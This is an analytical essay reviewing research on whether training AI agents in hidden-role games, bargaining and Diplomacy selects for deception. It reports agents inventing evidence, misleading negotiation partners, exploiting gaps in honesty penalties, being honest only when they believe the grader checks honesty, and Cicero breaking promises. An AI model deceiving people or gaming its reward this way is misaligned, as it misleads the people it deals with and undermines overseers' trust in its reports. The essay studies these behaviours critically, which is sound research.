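In Werewolf, a few players are secretly werewolves and know one another, while the villagers know only their own roles. The players talk, then vote to remove a suspect, and the werewolves win once the remaining villagers no longer outnumber them. Among Us adds physical evidence. Crewmates do tasks in a set of rooms while one or more imposters try to kill them, and when someone reports a body, the players discuss it and vote. In Avalon, the players approve teams for missions that a hidden evil side wants to sabotage.

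In Werewolf, the two sides have opposite interests and their messages are cheap talk, so villagers would have no reason to believe a known werewolf. But they don't know who the werewolves are, and they need to hear from each other. A werewolf that sounds like a villager exploits the villagers' trust in each other's honest messages, much as the drongo exploits other animals' trust in honest alarm calls. Unlike a poker player, it also has to make false statements.

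*Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Xia, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained a small language model to play Among Us, with four crewmates and one imposter, without examples of human play. Between messages, the game prompted each crewmate to say whom it would vote for and recorded the probability it gave to the true imposter. A crewmate's reward for speaking was the change in the sum of these probabilities. If a message moved three crewmates from 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 to 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6, the speaker received a reward of 0.7. Imposters received the same quantity with its sign reversed. Both sides were also rewarded for winning, and crewmates were trained directly to name the imposter. Each side then trained for several rounds against earlier versions of the other.

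Before training, the model rambled and invented a wider setting for the game. Afterwards, crewmates named suspects and backed up their accusations with observations, such as seeing a player leave the room where the body was. They won twice as often as crewmates trained only on the game's rewards. Imposters copied the way crewmates talked and responded to accusations by accusing someone else, and crewmates who hadn't seen the murder sometimes believed them.

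The crewmates' own lies are more revealing because there was no conflict of interest over the vote. Crewmates sometimes made up whatever evidence would best persuade the others to eject the true imposter, which the others also wanted to do. The reward measured only whether beliefs about the imposter became more accurate, and an invented sighting could achieve that as well as a real one, even though it misled listeners about what had happened. Sarkar and colleagues consider this habit potentially dangerous outside the game and call for training that also optimises for truthfulness.

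It is hard to say how much of this deception the training created. The untrained model already made things up, so the reward may have preserved made-up claims that happened to persuade. When facing strong crewmates, untrained imposters also counter-accused, though less than trained ones. Sarkar and colleagues describe these changes but don't report how often each side made false statements before and after training.

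When all the crewmates trained together, they also sometimes learned to make lying useless by staying silent in discussions and voting out whoever spoke, who was always the imposter. This worked almost perfectly until an imposter learned the convention. The researchers prevented it by holding one crewmate's policy fixed, so that the others had to keep talking.

Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *One Model, All Roles*, had a single model play every role in Werewolf and rewarded the copies on the winning side. Players eliminated early received 75% of their side's reward. The werewolves' win rate rose from about 55% to 72%. Werewolves claimed to be the Seer, a villager who can learn other players' roles, and urged votes against innocent players. Of the werewolves that survived to the end of the game, 59% concealed their identity effectively and 43% steered votes towards villagers, compared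 with 35% and 26% of those the villagers eliminated earlier.

These percentages show that deception was correlated with survival, as one would expect if the reward favoured it. They don't show that training made deception more common, because they compare players within games, not the model before and after training. The model also first learned by imitating games between human experts, which presumably contained plenty of false claims to be the Seer, so self-play may have refined a skill it already had.

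### Rewarding the win or rewarding the influence

A third training study casts doubt on the idea that rewarding victory is enough to produce a good liar. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) trained one player at a time in six hidden-information games, giving it 1 if its side won and 0 otherwise. The other players were language models that didn't learn. Progress was erratic, with the average reward in Werewolf peaking at about 0.88 and ending at 0.38, and in Avalon rising only from 0.23 to 0.39. A win depends on so many statements, votes and other players' mistakes that the reward gives little information about whether a particular lie helped.

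In Avalon training with the player fixed to one role, only the Assassin improved steadily. The Assassin is on the evil side and can still win a lost game by correctly guessing which player is Merlin, the good player who knows who is evil. It learned to give short replies that agreed with the others and to concentrate on the final guess. This looks like the behavior of the foraging robots that stopped lighting up near the food. Training to win can make a deceiver quieter when reading others is more useful than persuading them.

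Rewarding influence directly produced different behaviour. Zhang and colleagues gave the player the role of the Minion, who knows who the werewolf is and wins if the werewolf survives the vote. The Minion chose an innocent target and earned its reward when other players voted for that target instead of the werewolf. All five models got better at this, by 2% to 29%. The training selected directly for misleading influence, since the task was to get an innocent player condemned. But the other players never learned from being fooled, so the results may overstate how well such accusations would work on players that adapt.

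Training players to recognise hidden roles brought steadier gains, raising one model's accuracy at identifying each Avalon player's side from about 55% to 78%. Zhang and colleagues warn that an agent optimised only for its effect on others may influence them effectively but in misaligned ways. Sarkar's crewmates illustrate this risk, since even a reward for guiding listeners towards the truth led them to invent evidence.

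### What models do without training on the game

Much of the research on hidden-role games observes existing models without training them, so it measures how much deception the games elicit, not whether training selects for it. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski and Weninger, 2026) ran 1,100 games of a text version of Among Us in which every player was a copy of Llama 3.2, and used another model, Gemini, to classify what the players said. Of the utterances Gemini labelled deceptive, 91.2% were equivocation, meaning vague or non-committal talk, such as a player saying they had been near a room but hadn't really seen what happened. Another 2.2% were falsehoods, and 0.7% concealed a relevant fact.

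None of these forms of deception reliably predicted who won. Equivocation did rise with the number of players voted out, which Milkowski and Weninger interpret as a response to growing suspicion. But games with more ejections also have more meetings, and so more talk of every kind. The two also suggest that safety training discourages models from stating falsehoods but not from being vague. This is plausible, though they didn't test a model without safety training. The players were also not very good. About 98% of what they said was proposals and instructions, such as suggesting that everyone check a certain room. Vague talk may therefore have failed to win games because Llama 3.2 plays poorly, rather than because vagueness is ineffective.

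More recent models differ so much that results from one are a poor guide to the others. *Four Bridges* (2026) describes a game in which one agent knows which room is deadly and the others don't. The informed agent behaved deceptively in 6% of runs when it was GPT-5.6 Terra, and in every run when it was Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 or Grok 4.6. The two Claude models usually proposed the deadly room to another agent, while Grok mostly kept silent or endorsed a plan that would send another agent there. Which company developed the model doesn't explain the differences, since rates ranged from 59% to 100% among Claude models and from 6% to 90% among GPT models. The cause is presumably something in the models' earlier training, but the experiment can't identify it.

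### Deceiving and detecting

Deception would be less worrying if agents that learned to deceive also learned to detect deception. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Among Us*, compared the two skills in 18 models available in April 2025, none of which had trained on the game. They ran 2,054 games, each with five crewmates and two imposters drawn at random from these models. They gave each model two Elo ratings, as used in chess, one for its results as an imposter and one for its results as a crewmate. A rating rises after a win, and rises more if the opposing side had the higher average rating.

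Models trained by reinforcement learning to reason through tasks, such as DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were much better imposters than the other models, but performed only about as well as smaller and older models as crewmates. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso conclude that frontier AI progress was improving deception more than detection.

The ratings may exaggerate this gap. An imposter is one of two on its team, while a crewmate is one of five and may have weak teammates. A model's skill at detecting lies can therefore affect the result less than its skill at lying, so crewmate ratings would be closer together even if models differed equally in both skills. Both ratings also depend on more than conversation, since imposters have to kill without witnesses and crewmates can win by finishing their tasks. And because the reasoning models differed from the others in many ways, the comparison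 can't show that reinforcement learning caused the difference.

Results are more encouraging in studies that train the detectors. Zhang and colleagues also trained a model to play all the villagers in nine-player Werewolf, rewarding it for identifying roles and coordinating votes. It won between 72% and 96% of games against werewolves played by each of nine models. Those werewolves had no special training, so the contest was uneven. In Sarkar's experiment both sides trained, and the crewmates' win rate settled between 51% and 56% even against imposters trained specifically to beat them. Neither result suggests that deception inevitably beats detection, at least when detectors get as much practice as deceivers and learn afterwards who was lying.

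### Does it carry over?

A program that can only play a game cannot deceive anyone outside it. The poker program Libratus, for example, can only choose bets. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* discusses a hidden-role agent that predicts how each action would change other players' beliefs about its role, and judges that the agent could not function outside such a game. The agent needs opponents who are trying to work out its role, and a fixed set of actions to choose from.

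A language model uses the same words and weights to play Werewolf as to answer a customer, so what it learns in a game could carry over to other tasks, and some of it does. *SPIRAL* (2025) reports that self-play on noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker and a simple negotiation game improved models' scores on eight reasoning tests by up to 10%. *GameSmith* (2026) extends the approach to 29 families of games and also looks for gains in general reasoning. But no published study seems to have trained a language model on a game that rewards deception and then tested its honesty on unrelated tasks. Ying and colleagues found that deceptive strategies carried over from one bidding scenario to another, but all of those scenarios were the same kind of contest.

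The nearest evidence comes from models that learned bad behaviour outside games. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025), models fine-tuned on seriously incorrect medical answers deceived 34% of the time on a separate test, compared with 22% for models fine-tuned on ordinary medical answers. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that training on bad advice in one field can make a model misbehave broadly. It also reports that models which learned to cheat on real coding tasks became more deceptive without becoming broadly misaligned.

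Training on a game may not have this effect, because the other players have agreed to be lied to, whereas bad medical advice harms someone who asked for help. A model trained on Werewolf could learn the narrow rule that werewolves mislead villagers, or the broad rule that misleading people is a good way to succeed, and both would earn the same reward. The narrow rule seems more likely when the prompt always announces a game, and the broad one when a model trains on many competitive tasks that have little in common except that they reward deception. Even a broad habit might be reversible. In the same work on emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on 200 harmless examples removed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code.

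One finding makes transfer a little more plausible. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of the model Phi-4, using examples in which a prompt told the model to pretend to be honest or dishonest. Although the classifier was not trained on any data from Among Us, it ranked a deceptive move in the game above a non-deceptive one 99% of the time. If deceiving in a game uses the same internal features as dishonesty in general, rewarding one could strengthen the other. However, nearly all the deceptive moves came from imposters, so the classifier may partly have been detecting the imposter role rather than deception.

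Honesty is also hard to measure outside the game. MASK, a published test of how readily a model lies, often puts the model in a fictional situation. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) reports that most of these situations do not convince larger, newer models. If a model trained on Werewolf lied more in such a test, the training might only have made it more likely to play along with fiction.

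A better test would train one copy of a model on a hidden-role game and another copy, for just as long, on a competitive game with no hidden information, such as noughts and crosses. Both copies would then do ordinary work in which telling the truth is inconvenient, such as telling a user that code the model wrote had failed. If the first copy misreported its failures more often, the deception it learned in the game would have carried over to other work.

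## Agents trained to bargain

In bargaining, unlike poker, two honest players can both gain. If one cares mostly about hats and the other mostly about books, they can make a good trade once they find this out. But each also wants the larger share, and a player that reveals how much it wants something may have to give up more to get it.

In a bargaining game that AI researchers often use, two players divide a small pile of books, hats and balls. Each has private point values for the items, and the whole pile is worth 10 points to each of them. They exchange messages, and if they agree on a division, each scores the value of what it receives. Otherwise, both score 0.

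Say the pile holds four books, two hats and a ball. The first player values each hat at 5 and everything else at 0. The second values each book at 1, each hat at 2 and the ball at 2. The second player will accept whichever division seems to bring the two scores closest together, as long as nothing goes to a player that has no use for it.

| First player's claim | Division | Scores as the second player sees them | True scores |
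|---|---|---|---|
| Hats 5, books 0 (true) | One hat each, the rest to the second player | 5 and 8 | 5 and 8 |
| Hats 3, books 1 (false) | Both hats to the first player, the rest to the second | 6 and 6 | 10 and 6 |

The first player pretends to want the books so that giving them up looks like a concession. As a result, the first player gains 5 points and the second loses 2. The combined score rises from 13 to 16, so the deception would look like an improvement on a measure of joint success.

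The incentive to lie doesn't depend on learning. *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains* works out similar cases for programs that bargain over who moves which blocks. In one case, an agent understates its goal, which leaves only one plan the two can agree on, and in that plan its partner does nearly all the work. The plan seems to bring the lying agent no benefit but is worth 6 to it, and the agent gains by lying under each negotiation procedure the paper considers.

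### Feigned interest

*Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) includes a negotiation between a trained agent and a person with exactly the values above. The agent first offered the ball in return for everything else, including four books that were worthless to it. The person refused. The agent then asked for only the hats, the person accepted, and they scored 10 and 6.

Lewis and colleagues collected 5,808 negotiations between paid crowd workers and trained a small neural network to imitate them. The network wrote fluently but gave in too easily, so they trained it further with reinforcement learning, using the agent's own score as the reward. They called this self-play, but the partner was a fixed copy of the imitation model, because the agents drifted away from human language when both learned. Some versions also planned ahead by drafting ten messages before each turn, simulating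 the rest of the conversation five times for each, and sending the one with the best expected score.

Reinforcement learning raised the average score against the imitation model from 5.4 to 7.1, and adding planning raised it to 8.3. When the agent with both improvements reached a deal with a person, it averaged 8.0 to the person's 7.1, but 43% of its negotiations with people ended without a deal. Its average over all of them was 4.6, about the same as the imitation model's 4.7. Many people preferred to score nothing rather than give in to a stubborn opponent, and training with a simulated partner had not prepared the agent for that.

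Lewis and colleagues say they found "numerous cases" of feigned interest and conclude that their agents learned to deceive without anyone designing them to. The evidence for this famous result is thin, because they give one example and no count, and they don't compare how often people, the imitation model and the trained agents used the tactic. The agent in the example also planned ahead, so its request for books that were worthless to it may have come from the planning rather than from training. The request could also have been an ordinary opening bid, since negotiators commonly start by asking for nearly everything, or a mistake, if the agent sometimes lost track of its own values.

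Reinforcement learning more likely strengthened the tactic than created it. Lewis and colleagues describe the crowd workers as generally honest, which implies that some were not. In the published example, the person turned down the first offer by saying that the ball would give them nothing, although it was worth 2 points to them. Reinforcement learning can only reward messages that the agent already sometimes writes, and the planning step chose among drafts by the same model. The training was also short, lasting only 4,086 simulated conversations. To settle the question, researchers would have to count requests for worthless items in the human dialogues, in the imitation model's output and in the output of the trained agent without planning.

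A second habit shows more clearly how a fixed partner can shape what an agent learns. The trained agents often began a message with "Deal" or "I agree" and then made a counter-offer, which frustrated human partners. In the human dialogues, such words usually came near the end, and the other person rarely kept haggling. Lewis and colleagues suggest that the agents had therefore learned to expect these words to get an offer accepted.

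### Offers and cheap talk

*Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) used a similar game but gave its agents no human examples. The agents could communicate through concrete offers, which became binding if the other side accepted, or through nonbinding strings of symbols that had no meaning at the start. Some agents received only their own score as a reward, while others received the sum of both scores.

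The table shows how much of the best possible joint score each pair achieved.

| Reward | Neither channel | Talk only | Both channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own score | 77% | 75% | 87% |
| Joint score | 95% | 99% | 92% |

The self-interested agents learned to negotiate through offers but did not benefit from messages alone. Their messages mostly repeated a single symbol. Cao and colleagues trained a classifier to guess each agent's values from the messages. It was right 21% of the time for one agent and 25% for the other, when chance was 20%. With a joint reward, it was right 81% of the time for the agent that moved second. The first mover's messages still revealed little, but one agent needed to know only the other's values to work out the best division.

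The agents with a joint reward did best with talk alone, and they did slightly worse with both talk and offers than with neither. Cao and colleagues suspect that agents with both channels settled for the offers because their built-in meaning made them much easier to learn.

Communication between self-interested agents failed more completely than theory requires. In Crawford and Sobel's standard example, a small conflict of interest only makes messages vaguer, although Cao and colleagues take Crawford and Sobel to predict no communication once interests diverge by a finite amount. In the negotiation game, the agents' messages ended up carrying no information, even though both agents could have gained by revealing which items they cared about least. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* mentions a similar failure in another kind of social dilemma. Noukhovitch and colleagues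 later got self-interested agents to communicate in a modified version of the game, so the original set-up was probably part of the problem.

The babbling agents didn't deceive each other either, because their symbols never acquired an honest meaning that the agents could exploit with a false message. A language model that learns to bargain is more like the drongo, because its partner already responds to what it says.

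The offers do show that agents can learn some tactics without human examples. The first agent's opening demand exceeded what it finally got by 24% of its maximum score, and the second agent's did so by 18%. But opening high may just be hard bargaining, and it doesn't have to involve asking for worthless items.

In another experiment, a self-interested agent trained with a community of ten agents, one of which valued the joint score. When the agents could exchange only offers and the self-interested agent moved first, it got 81% of its maximum score with that partner if it couldn't tell the ten apart, and 96% if it could. Recognition helped the agent find the partner that was easiest to exploit, whereas Siberian jays use it to protect themselves from deceivers.

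### Language models trained for profit

*Used Car Salesbots?* by Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) provides the best evidence that training to bargain selects for dishonesty. In its game, a buyer with a secret maximum price and a seller with a secret minimum haggle over cheap goods such as a kilogram of rice. In each round, both name a price and send a message. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the average of the two. If the buyer would pay up to $2 and the seller would accept as little as $1, they are dividing a surplus of $1. A judge model that can see both secret prices rates each player's honesty from 0 (outright lies) through 2 (withholding information without lying) to 4 (fully helpful, even against its own interest).

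Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to maximise its own profit in one role while an untrained copy played the other. They used two training algorithms and tested the model on the same scenarios before and after training. These are the results when the trained player knew both secret prices and its partner knew only its own.

| Trained role | Change in honesty | Change in price, as a share of the surplus |
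|---|---|---|
| Buyer, either algorithm | about −0.35 | about −45% |
| Seller, first algorithm | −0.44 | +35% |
| Seller, second algorithm | −0.72 | +47% |

With the second algorithm, the average price rose above the buyer's maximum, so the untrained buyer lost money on the average deal. Honesty also fell when the researchers tested the models on goods costing up to thousands of dollars, and a second judge from another company also found a decline. Deception was not part of the reward, so training selected for it rather than only eliciting it. The study lacks a comparison model trained for just as long on the two players' combined profit, which would show how much of the change came from the conflict of interest.

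The trained buyer and seller seem to have learned different things. When the researchers blocked all messages, the buyer's price advantage shrank from 22% of the surplus to 1%, so that advantage had depended on talk. Without messages, the seller kept its high prices but closed only 2.5% of deals instead of 63%. In a published example from a model trained in both roles, the messages were the same bland pleasantries as before training, and only the prices had become extreme. The judge reads the prices along with the messages, so part of the drop in sellers' honesty scores may reflect more extreme prices rather than more lying.

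Miceli-Barone and colleagues tested whether a partner that also learns would stop believing such messages. They had one model learn both roles by playing itself. When neither side knew the other's limit, the seller's honesty fell by 0.24 or 0.43, depending on the algorithm, and the buyer became slightly more trusting. The pair also closed fewer deals, which wasted up to 14% of the available surplus.

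The training also built on an existing habit of misleading partners. Five models without this training, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, scored between 1.0 and 1.3 for honesty when they knew both prices. They didn't profit from the deception, since the player with less information got more than half of the surplus in these games. That player opened with tough demands because it didn't know the other side's limit, while the better-informed player conceded too much. The habit must therefore have come from earlier training or from the prompt's request to bargain.

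Other recent studies train language models to negotiate but measure only the deals they reach. In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) trained seller models of four sizes, rewarding each for its own gains from contracts with seven to ten terms. At the lower of two learning rates, the buyers' losses amounted to about 90% of what the two largest sellers gained. At triple that rate, the losses amounted to about half of the sellers' gains, and the two sides' combined gains rose. The largest seller named specific terms in its first message in 26% of negotiations before training and in 99.7% after training at the higher rate. A model can open ambitiously without lying, so it can learn to take more from its partner without necessarily becoming less honest.

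Reinforcement learning doesn't always make a bargainer tougher, either. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) trained models to imitate example negotiations, which roughly doubled the models' share of the surplus but led them to close fewer deals. After reinforcement learning, the models closed more deals again but kept only part of that gain in surplus. The researchers attribute this to the reward, which taught the models to close deals and didn't distinguish a sensible refusal from a bad bargain.

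### Measuring what the listener believes

A count of false statements misses a seller that misleads by changing the subject. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, therefore measured what happened to the listener. They used four tasks:

- A seller persuades a buyer to view a house, which has a garage and a basement but is small, noisy and without a backyard.
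- A nutritionist persuades a patient to adopt habits that raise energy levels.
- A charity worker asks for a donation, knowing that only 65% of the money reaches children, while competing charities pass on more than 80%.
- Two players divide books, hats and balls.

In each task, one language model spoke to another that had no instruction to be suspicious. A language model also estimated what the listener believed about each relevant fact before and after the conversation. The measure, which Abdulhai and colleagues call belief misalignment, is

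*D* = (‖*φ* − *b*₁‖ − ‖*φ* − *b*₀‖)/*n*,

where *φ* lists the true facts, *b*₀ and *b*₁ are the listener's beliefs at the start and the end, *n* is the number of messages the speaker sent, and ‖ ‖ adds up the errors. If a buyer begins with one wrong belief about the house and has three after four messages, *D* is (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5. It is negative if the buyer ends up closer to the truth. The published scores are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so a score of 0.4 doesn't mean that 40% of the statements were lies.

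Twenty people rated 60 of the dialogues for deception. Their ratings correlated at 0.79 with belief misalignment, 0.74 with a measure of how far the listener's beliefs moved, whether towards the truth or away from it, and 0.61 with a count of falsehoods. With so few dialogues, the difference between 0.79 and 0.74 may be due to chance.

Abdulhai and colleagues report that models deceived in 26% of their turns without being instructed to, and that models trained on human feedback, a standard safety method, did so at a rate of 43%. These figures don't show that safety training made deception more common, because the 26% is the share of messages that a judge model labeled deceptive, while the 43% appears to be on the scale of the belief scores. The study allows a fairer comparison with two Llama models, which it includes before and after instruction tuning, the stage that turns a raw text predictor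 into an assistant.

| Task | Llama 8B, before | Llama 8B, after | Llama 70B, before | Llama 70B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| Nutrition | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Charity | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Books, hats and balls | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

The average over both models fell slightly, from 0.43 to 0.39. Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning reduces deception in cooperative tasks but often increases it in strategic ones. In these pairs, deception increased only in the house task. The larger model's score more than tripled there, perhaps because the raw version hardly tried to sell the house.

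Pressure to succeed didn't always make models more misleading. In the game of books, hats and balls, telling them to maximise their own score at all costs markedly lowered belief misalignment. None of the models had trained on the tasks, so all of these figures measure behaviour elicited by prompts.

### The cost of rewarding honesty

Abdulhai and colleagues then trained the smaller raw model as a house seller, using different rewards. KTO and PPO in the table are training algorithms.

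| Seller | Task success | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Raw model | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Instruction-tuned model | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Imitates filtered dialogues | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Rewarded for task success (KTO) | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Rewarded for success and low misalignment (KTO) | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Rewarded for low misalignment (PPO) | 0.40 | 0.11 |

The study reports a 77.6% reduction, from 0.49 to 0.11, on this one task, comparing the PPO seller with the instruction-tuned model. Compared with the raw model, from which training started, the reduction is 74%.

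Task success fell by almost a quarter, a substantial loss, though Abdulhai and colleagues don't consider it a significant sacrifice. Honesty may not have caused the loss, because the seller rewarded only for task success did just as badly. Since that seller never learned to sell better, its results also don't show whether rewarding sales selects for deception. The model that imitated filtered dialogues cut misalignment by 40% without losing any task success, so models may be able to become much more honest with little loss of task success.

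A seller that tells the truth in this task should lose some buyers, because the house never had everything the buyer wanted and some would come only if they were misled. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) also found that honesty reduced sales, using a different method. It adjusted the internal activations of a model that was playing a salesperson. Pushing the model towards honesty lowered its sales, but at a given level of honesty it sold more than a model that had only been prompted to be honest.

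A developer who adds an honesty penalty to a reward also has to decide how large to make it. The reward might be *S* − *λD*, where *S* is task success, *D* is belief misalignment and *λ* is the weight on honesty. A lie that raises *S* by 0.3 and *D* by 0.5 then lowers the reward only if *λ* is above 0.6. If *λ* were 0.4, training would remove lies that raise *D* by the same amount but *S* by less than 0.2, and keep those that raise *S* by more. Average belief misalignment would fall, but the agent would still deceive when it had most to gain.

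Telling a model to be honest was unreliable. In the house task, Google's Gemma 2 scored lower with this instruction (0.33 instead of 0.48), but the larger Llama assistant scored higher (0.75 instead of 0.67). An earlier approach put the penalty in the reward without judging beliefs. According to Miceli-Barone and colleagues, Liao and colleagues built a hand-coded detector of falsehoods in 2022 and used it to penalise a bargaining model for lying.

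### What an honesty penalty misses

A penalty on belief misalignment covers only the facts on the developer's list. Abdulhai and colleagues give the example of a seller who truthfully says that a house has many bathrooms, so that the buyer wrongly assumes it has many bedrooms. If bedrooms aren't on the list, the seller isn't penalized. A lie can also go unpenalized if it leads to a true belief. If a small house has many bedrooms, falsely calling it big may bring the buyer's estimate of the number of bedrooms closer to the truth. The crewmates that invented sightings of the real imposter in Among Us exploited a similar reward.

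The formula has other gaps. Because it compares only the first and last beliefs, it ignores a false claim that the seller withdraws before the end, even if the claim kept the buyer talking. A seller that says nothing about a noisy street leaves the buyer's belief unchanged and scores 0 for that feature. Dividing by the number of messages also makes long conversations look more honest, unless the rescaling corrects for it. Two new false beliefs count as 0.5 after four messages but 0.2 after ten.

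The result also depends on the listener. A lie may not change a sceptical buyer's beliefs, so the penalty would miss it even if it would have fooled someone else. If every training dialogue was about the same house, as the task description suggests, the seller could also have memorised accurate facts about that house without learning to report other facts honestly.

Agents may also learn to be honest only while they are being penalized for dishonesty. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) describes a simulated market in which false claims lower a merchant's reputation. The merchants were language models with fixed weights that received a note in their prompt when their reputation fell. They made up fewer claims after a fall but started again once their reputation recovered. Giving them a memory made the heaviest fabricators more consistently honest.

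Training can also make a model's honesty depend on who is checking. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) compared an early and a late training checkpoint from OpenAI's o3 line of models. The researchers led some copies of each checkpoint to believe that the grader rewarded honesty, and others to believe that it rewarded finishing the task. The belief made little difference to how often the early checkpoint deceived. The late one broke its promises in only 9% of cases when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, and far more often when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task. A second task, in which the model could succeed only by reporting falsified numbers, showed the same pattern. Abdulhai and colleagues tested their honest seller on the measure they had trained it on, so their results can't show how it would behave if it believed that only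 sales counted.

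## Cicero and language models at the Diplomacy board

Agreements in the board game Diplomacy are not binding, unlike an accepted offer in a bargaining game, so a player can promise help, benefit from the trust this earns, and then attack. Seven players each command a European power on the eve of the First World War and compete for 34 supply centres, the regions that count towards victory. A player who controls 18 wins outright. Before moving, players negotiate privately in pairs, then all submit their orders at the same time.

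Diplomacy players need each other because every unit is equally strong. An army that attacks a defended region alone only reaches a standoff, but it gets in if another unit supports it. Two players can therefore take ground together that neither could take alone. To do so, each often has to leave part of its own border thinly defended, which gives its partner a chance to attack. Since everyone moves at once, no player can wait to see whether the others keep their word. The agents in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* could make binding contracts, but under the normal rules nothing enforces a promise about the coming turn, and the players' interests only partly overlap.

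In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022) presented Cicero, a program that Meta built to play the game in English. They entered it in 40 online games against 82 people without telling them that one of the players was a program. Cicero averaged 25.8% of the available score, compared with 12.4% for its opponents. To judge whether competitive training taught Cicero to deceive its opponents, we need to know where its messages came from.

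### Moves first, then words

One part of Cicero planned moves, and another wrote messages to fit the plan. The planner first predicted everyone's moves from the board and the conversations so far, and picked the best move for Cicero. It then picked the move that would help Cicero most from those the message's recipient might plausibly make. A language model wrote the message based on these two moves, called the "intent". If the intent was for Cicero to enter Bulgaria with the other player's support, the model might write "Could you support me into BUL in return?" Filters discarded messages that were nonsensical or unwise. Cicero planned again whenever it sent or received a message, and at the end of the turn it played its latest plan.

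The planner assumed that people play partly to gain and partly out of habit. For each player, it looked for a policy π that maximises

*u*(π) − *λD*(π‖τ),

where *u* is the player's expected score, τ is how often people make each move after such a conversation, *D* measures how far π departs from τ, and *λ* sets the penalty for departing. The best policy gives each move *a* a probability proportional to τ(*a*)e^(*Q*(*a*)/*λ*), where *Q*(*a*) is the expected score from that move. Suppose 90% of people would keep a certain promise and 10% would break it, and that breaking it is worth an extra 0.02 of the total score. The planner would put the chance of a breach at 12% if *λ* were 0.1, and at 86% if it were 0.005.

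Having made a promise did little to stop Cicero from changing its plan. For its own move, Cicero chose the one with the highest *u*(*a*) + *λ* ln τ(*a*), with *λ* at only 0.003. In the same example, the penalty for breaking the promise would be 0.003 × ln(0.9/0.1), or about 0.007, so Cicero would break it for any larger gain. For comparison, an average player's whole score is 0.143. The planner also took no account of how Cicero's messages might affect its relationships in the long run.

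### Which parts learned from winning

| Part of Cicero | How it learned |
|---|---|
| Message writer | Imitated 12.9 million messages from 40,408 human games |
| Prediction of moves from conversations | Imitated human players |
| Judgement of positions and moves | Self-play, with a penalty for straying from human play |

The self-play games contained no conversation, because simulating it would have taken too much computation. Cicero was never rewarded for its messages in training, so training couldn't reinforce the ones that misled people. If the model that wrote the messages learned to deceive, it did so by imitating human players. But self-play did shape Cicero's moves, and so helped determine when it broke its word. Competitive training may therefore be partly responsible for the promises Cicero broke, but not for any it made in bad faith.

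One of the filters complicates this. According to the paper's supplement, Cicero drafted eight messages, predicted how the recipient would respond to each, and estimated how well its own planned move would then do. When the estimates differed enough, which the designers expected about 15% of the time, it discarded the three worst drafts. The designers wanted to stop Cicero from giving away its plans, but when it was about to attack, a draft that reassured the victim would also score better than one that put the victim on guard. The filter therefore selected messages for their strategic value, although it never changed the model that wrote them.

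### How its makers tried to keep it honest

People often lie in Diplomacy, so their messages are risky to imitate. Cicero's designers trained one model to label each human message with the moves it implied, then trained the language model on messages paired with those labels. If they had used the moves each sender went on to make, the language model would have learned to write "I'll support you" when the plan was to attack. They also removed from the labeling model's training data the 5% of turns most likely to provoke a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn". During play, Cicero gave the language model its real plan for the current turn, so the message should have matched the plan.

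The model that wrote Cicero's messages usually followed Cicero's plan. In 126 test situations, two expert players judged 93% of its unfiltered messages to be consistent with the plan. A further filter discarded messages that made Cicero's planned move seem less likely. In a test set with 20 messages that contradicted the plan, the filter caught 65% of them.

The design still left gaps. Human players rarely announce an attack to its victim, so the message-writing model had few honest examples to imitate when Cicero's plan was hostile. Plans for later turns came from a model that imitated people rather than from the planner, so a promise about next year didn't reflect the planner's output. Cicero could also send an honest message and then change its plan.

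### The charge of premeditated deception

Bakhtin and colleagues described Cicero as "largely honest and helpful" to the players it talked to. Mike Lewis, a member of the team who had also led the bargaining study in which agents feigned interest, made a stronger claim on Twitter. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Meta's new AI can beat human players at Diplomacy* quotes him as saying that Cicero is "designed to never intentionally backstab" but that "sometimes it changes its mind". *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* includes a longer version of the quotation, in which he explains that Cicero's messages correspond to its current plans.

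Park and colleagues disputed this in *AI Deception* after reading transcripts of the games, and called Cicero "an expert liar". In their main example, Cicero was playing France. It agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then told England it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England was convinced, Cicero told Germany they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues argue that Cicero can't just have changed its plan, because it reassured England only after planning the betrayal with Germany.

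They give three other examples. In the same game, Cicero agreed with England to keep a zone free of troops and soon afterwards proposed to Germany that the two of them attack England. Playing Austria, it broke a non-aggression agreement with Russia, then said it had expected Russia to attack first. After a ten-minute technical failure, it told a player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

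The two broken agreements fit Lewis's account, since each promise may have matched the plan when Cicero sent it. The girlfriend excuse had nothing to do with the planner, which handled only moves. Bakhtin and colleagues knew that the message writer invented personal details, because people chat about such things during games, and they had blocked about 100 words and phrases to reduce this. The message writer was probably imitating the kind of excuse people give.

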